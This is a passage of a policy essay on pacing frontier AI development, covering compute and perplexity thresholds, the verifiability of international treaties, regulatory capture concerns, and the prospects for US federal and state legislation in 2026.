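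This is one reason some people prefer perplexity. thezvi quotes Tenobrus, whom he identifies with METR, as saying that perplexity may not be exactly the right measure for pacing but is much better than computation alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using computation more efficiently. Perplexity reflects such gains if they improve pretraining. But outsiders would need access to the model and a trusted test set to check its perplexity, whereas a large chip order is hard to hide from the sellers.

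### Checking other countries

A national rule doesn't stop developers elsewhere. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as control over when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a stated level of capability. The group's earlier plan, AI 2040, put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks it may be good to start with domestic regulation. American rules would at least lead to the tests and inspection methods that a treaty would need.

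A treaty would be easier or harder to verify depending on where it sets the threshold. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training.

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days

A developer with 10,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 operations in 29 days. One with 1,000 chips would need less than ten months, and its computers would use only a megawatt or two of electricity, so a country could easily hide them in an ordinary industrial building. If the threshold were 10^27, reaching it in the same time would take 100,000 chips and well over 100 megawatts, which satellites and power companies would probably detect. A low threshold leaves more room for error about where the danger begins, but compliance is much harder to verify.

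NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's warning that agreements with authoritarian governments have to deal with the risk of secret cheating. Inspections would help, but each side would worry that the other's inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. The US would also have to give up some or all of its lead. Whether an agreement is worth these sacrifices depends mostly on how dangerous superintelligence is. A country has little reason to accept foreign inspectors if it expects to survive superintelligence, but it should accept a lot of inconvenience if it expects a disaster that an agreement could prevent.

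A small project training models in secret would have trouble keeping up with an open industry, because it couldn't easily hire the best researchers or buy the newest chips. But if a treaty halted the open industry's progress for several years, a secret project would have time to overtake it.

### Entrenched companies and lost benefits

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks rules for frontier companies would let the established ones "close the club" behind them. Freedom Bunker reports that he also complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but never how to align the officials who could switch it off.

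The first complaint is partly right. Amodei's rules would exempt small companies, such as a start-up making video software, and impose costs only when a company got close to the frontier and began to threaten Anthropic. A safety case that takes 50 specialists to write is a small expense for Anthropic but a large one for a new competitor. Amodei acknowledged in September that his company's calls for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself.

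The effect on competition would depend on the rule, though. A fixed ceiling or a limit on computation stops the leaders from advancing while everyone else catches up, so a company that wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to support one. Thresholds are better for incumbents because the companies with the most money and the best safety teams can meet them first. Governments could reduce this advantage by paying for the testing and publishing the methods.

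Le Pogam's second complaint applies to any enforceable rule, because an official could block a model to help a friend's company or punish a critic. Amodei would require authorities to follow a clear procedure when they block a model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Court appeals and published reasons would also help. But without a regulator, the heads of a few companies make the same decisions with less scrutiny.

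The benefits people would lose also vary with the rule. A ban limited to general superintelligence would still allow the mathematics model and most medical research, whereas a long pause at 10^25 operations would block much ordinary progress. If a year of delay loses 0.5% of superintelligence's value, as in the earlier example with a 10% risk, a permanent ban would be a mistake even if it prevented every disaster. Supporters of such a ban have to believe that the risk is much higher, that it won't fall with time, or that people would be better off without superintelligence even if it were safe.

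### The Trump administration and Congress

The Trump administration opposes mandatory licensing, under which a developer would need official permission before training or releasing a model. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and has argued for lighter ones because China could catch up.

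This argument is stronger than it may sound, because short delays add up. If a licence took three months and a company trained one frontier model a year, the company could lose up to three months each year to an unlicensed rival. Amodei estimates that American companies lead by 6 to 12 months, so at that rate the lead could be gone in two to four years. Officials could shorten the delay by reviewing a model's safety plan while the company prepares its data and chips.

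The administration relies on a voluntary White House accord with AI companies. Amodei welcomed the accord but argues that the public would be endangered if even one company backed out of its promises. This is the best argument for a binding rule, because the least careful developer is also the most likely to leave a voluntary agreement.

The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that the White House could still respond unfavourably to a bill.

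If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. A ban on superintelligence is unlikely to get those votes soon. A bill that requires testing and sets a few thresholds has a better chance, particularly if the companies it covers support it.

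The states show the same pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. That may change, since Democrats have just taken full control of six more states, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. A state could then adopt stricter thresholds than Washington would accept, unless a federal law prevented it. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state AI laws, but Amodei now says states should be free to go further in most areas.
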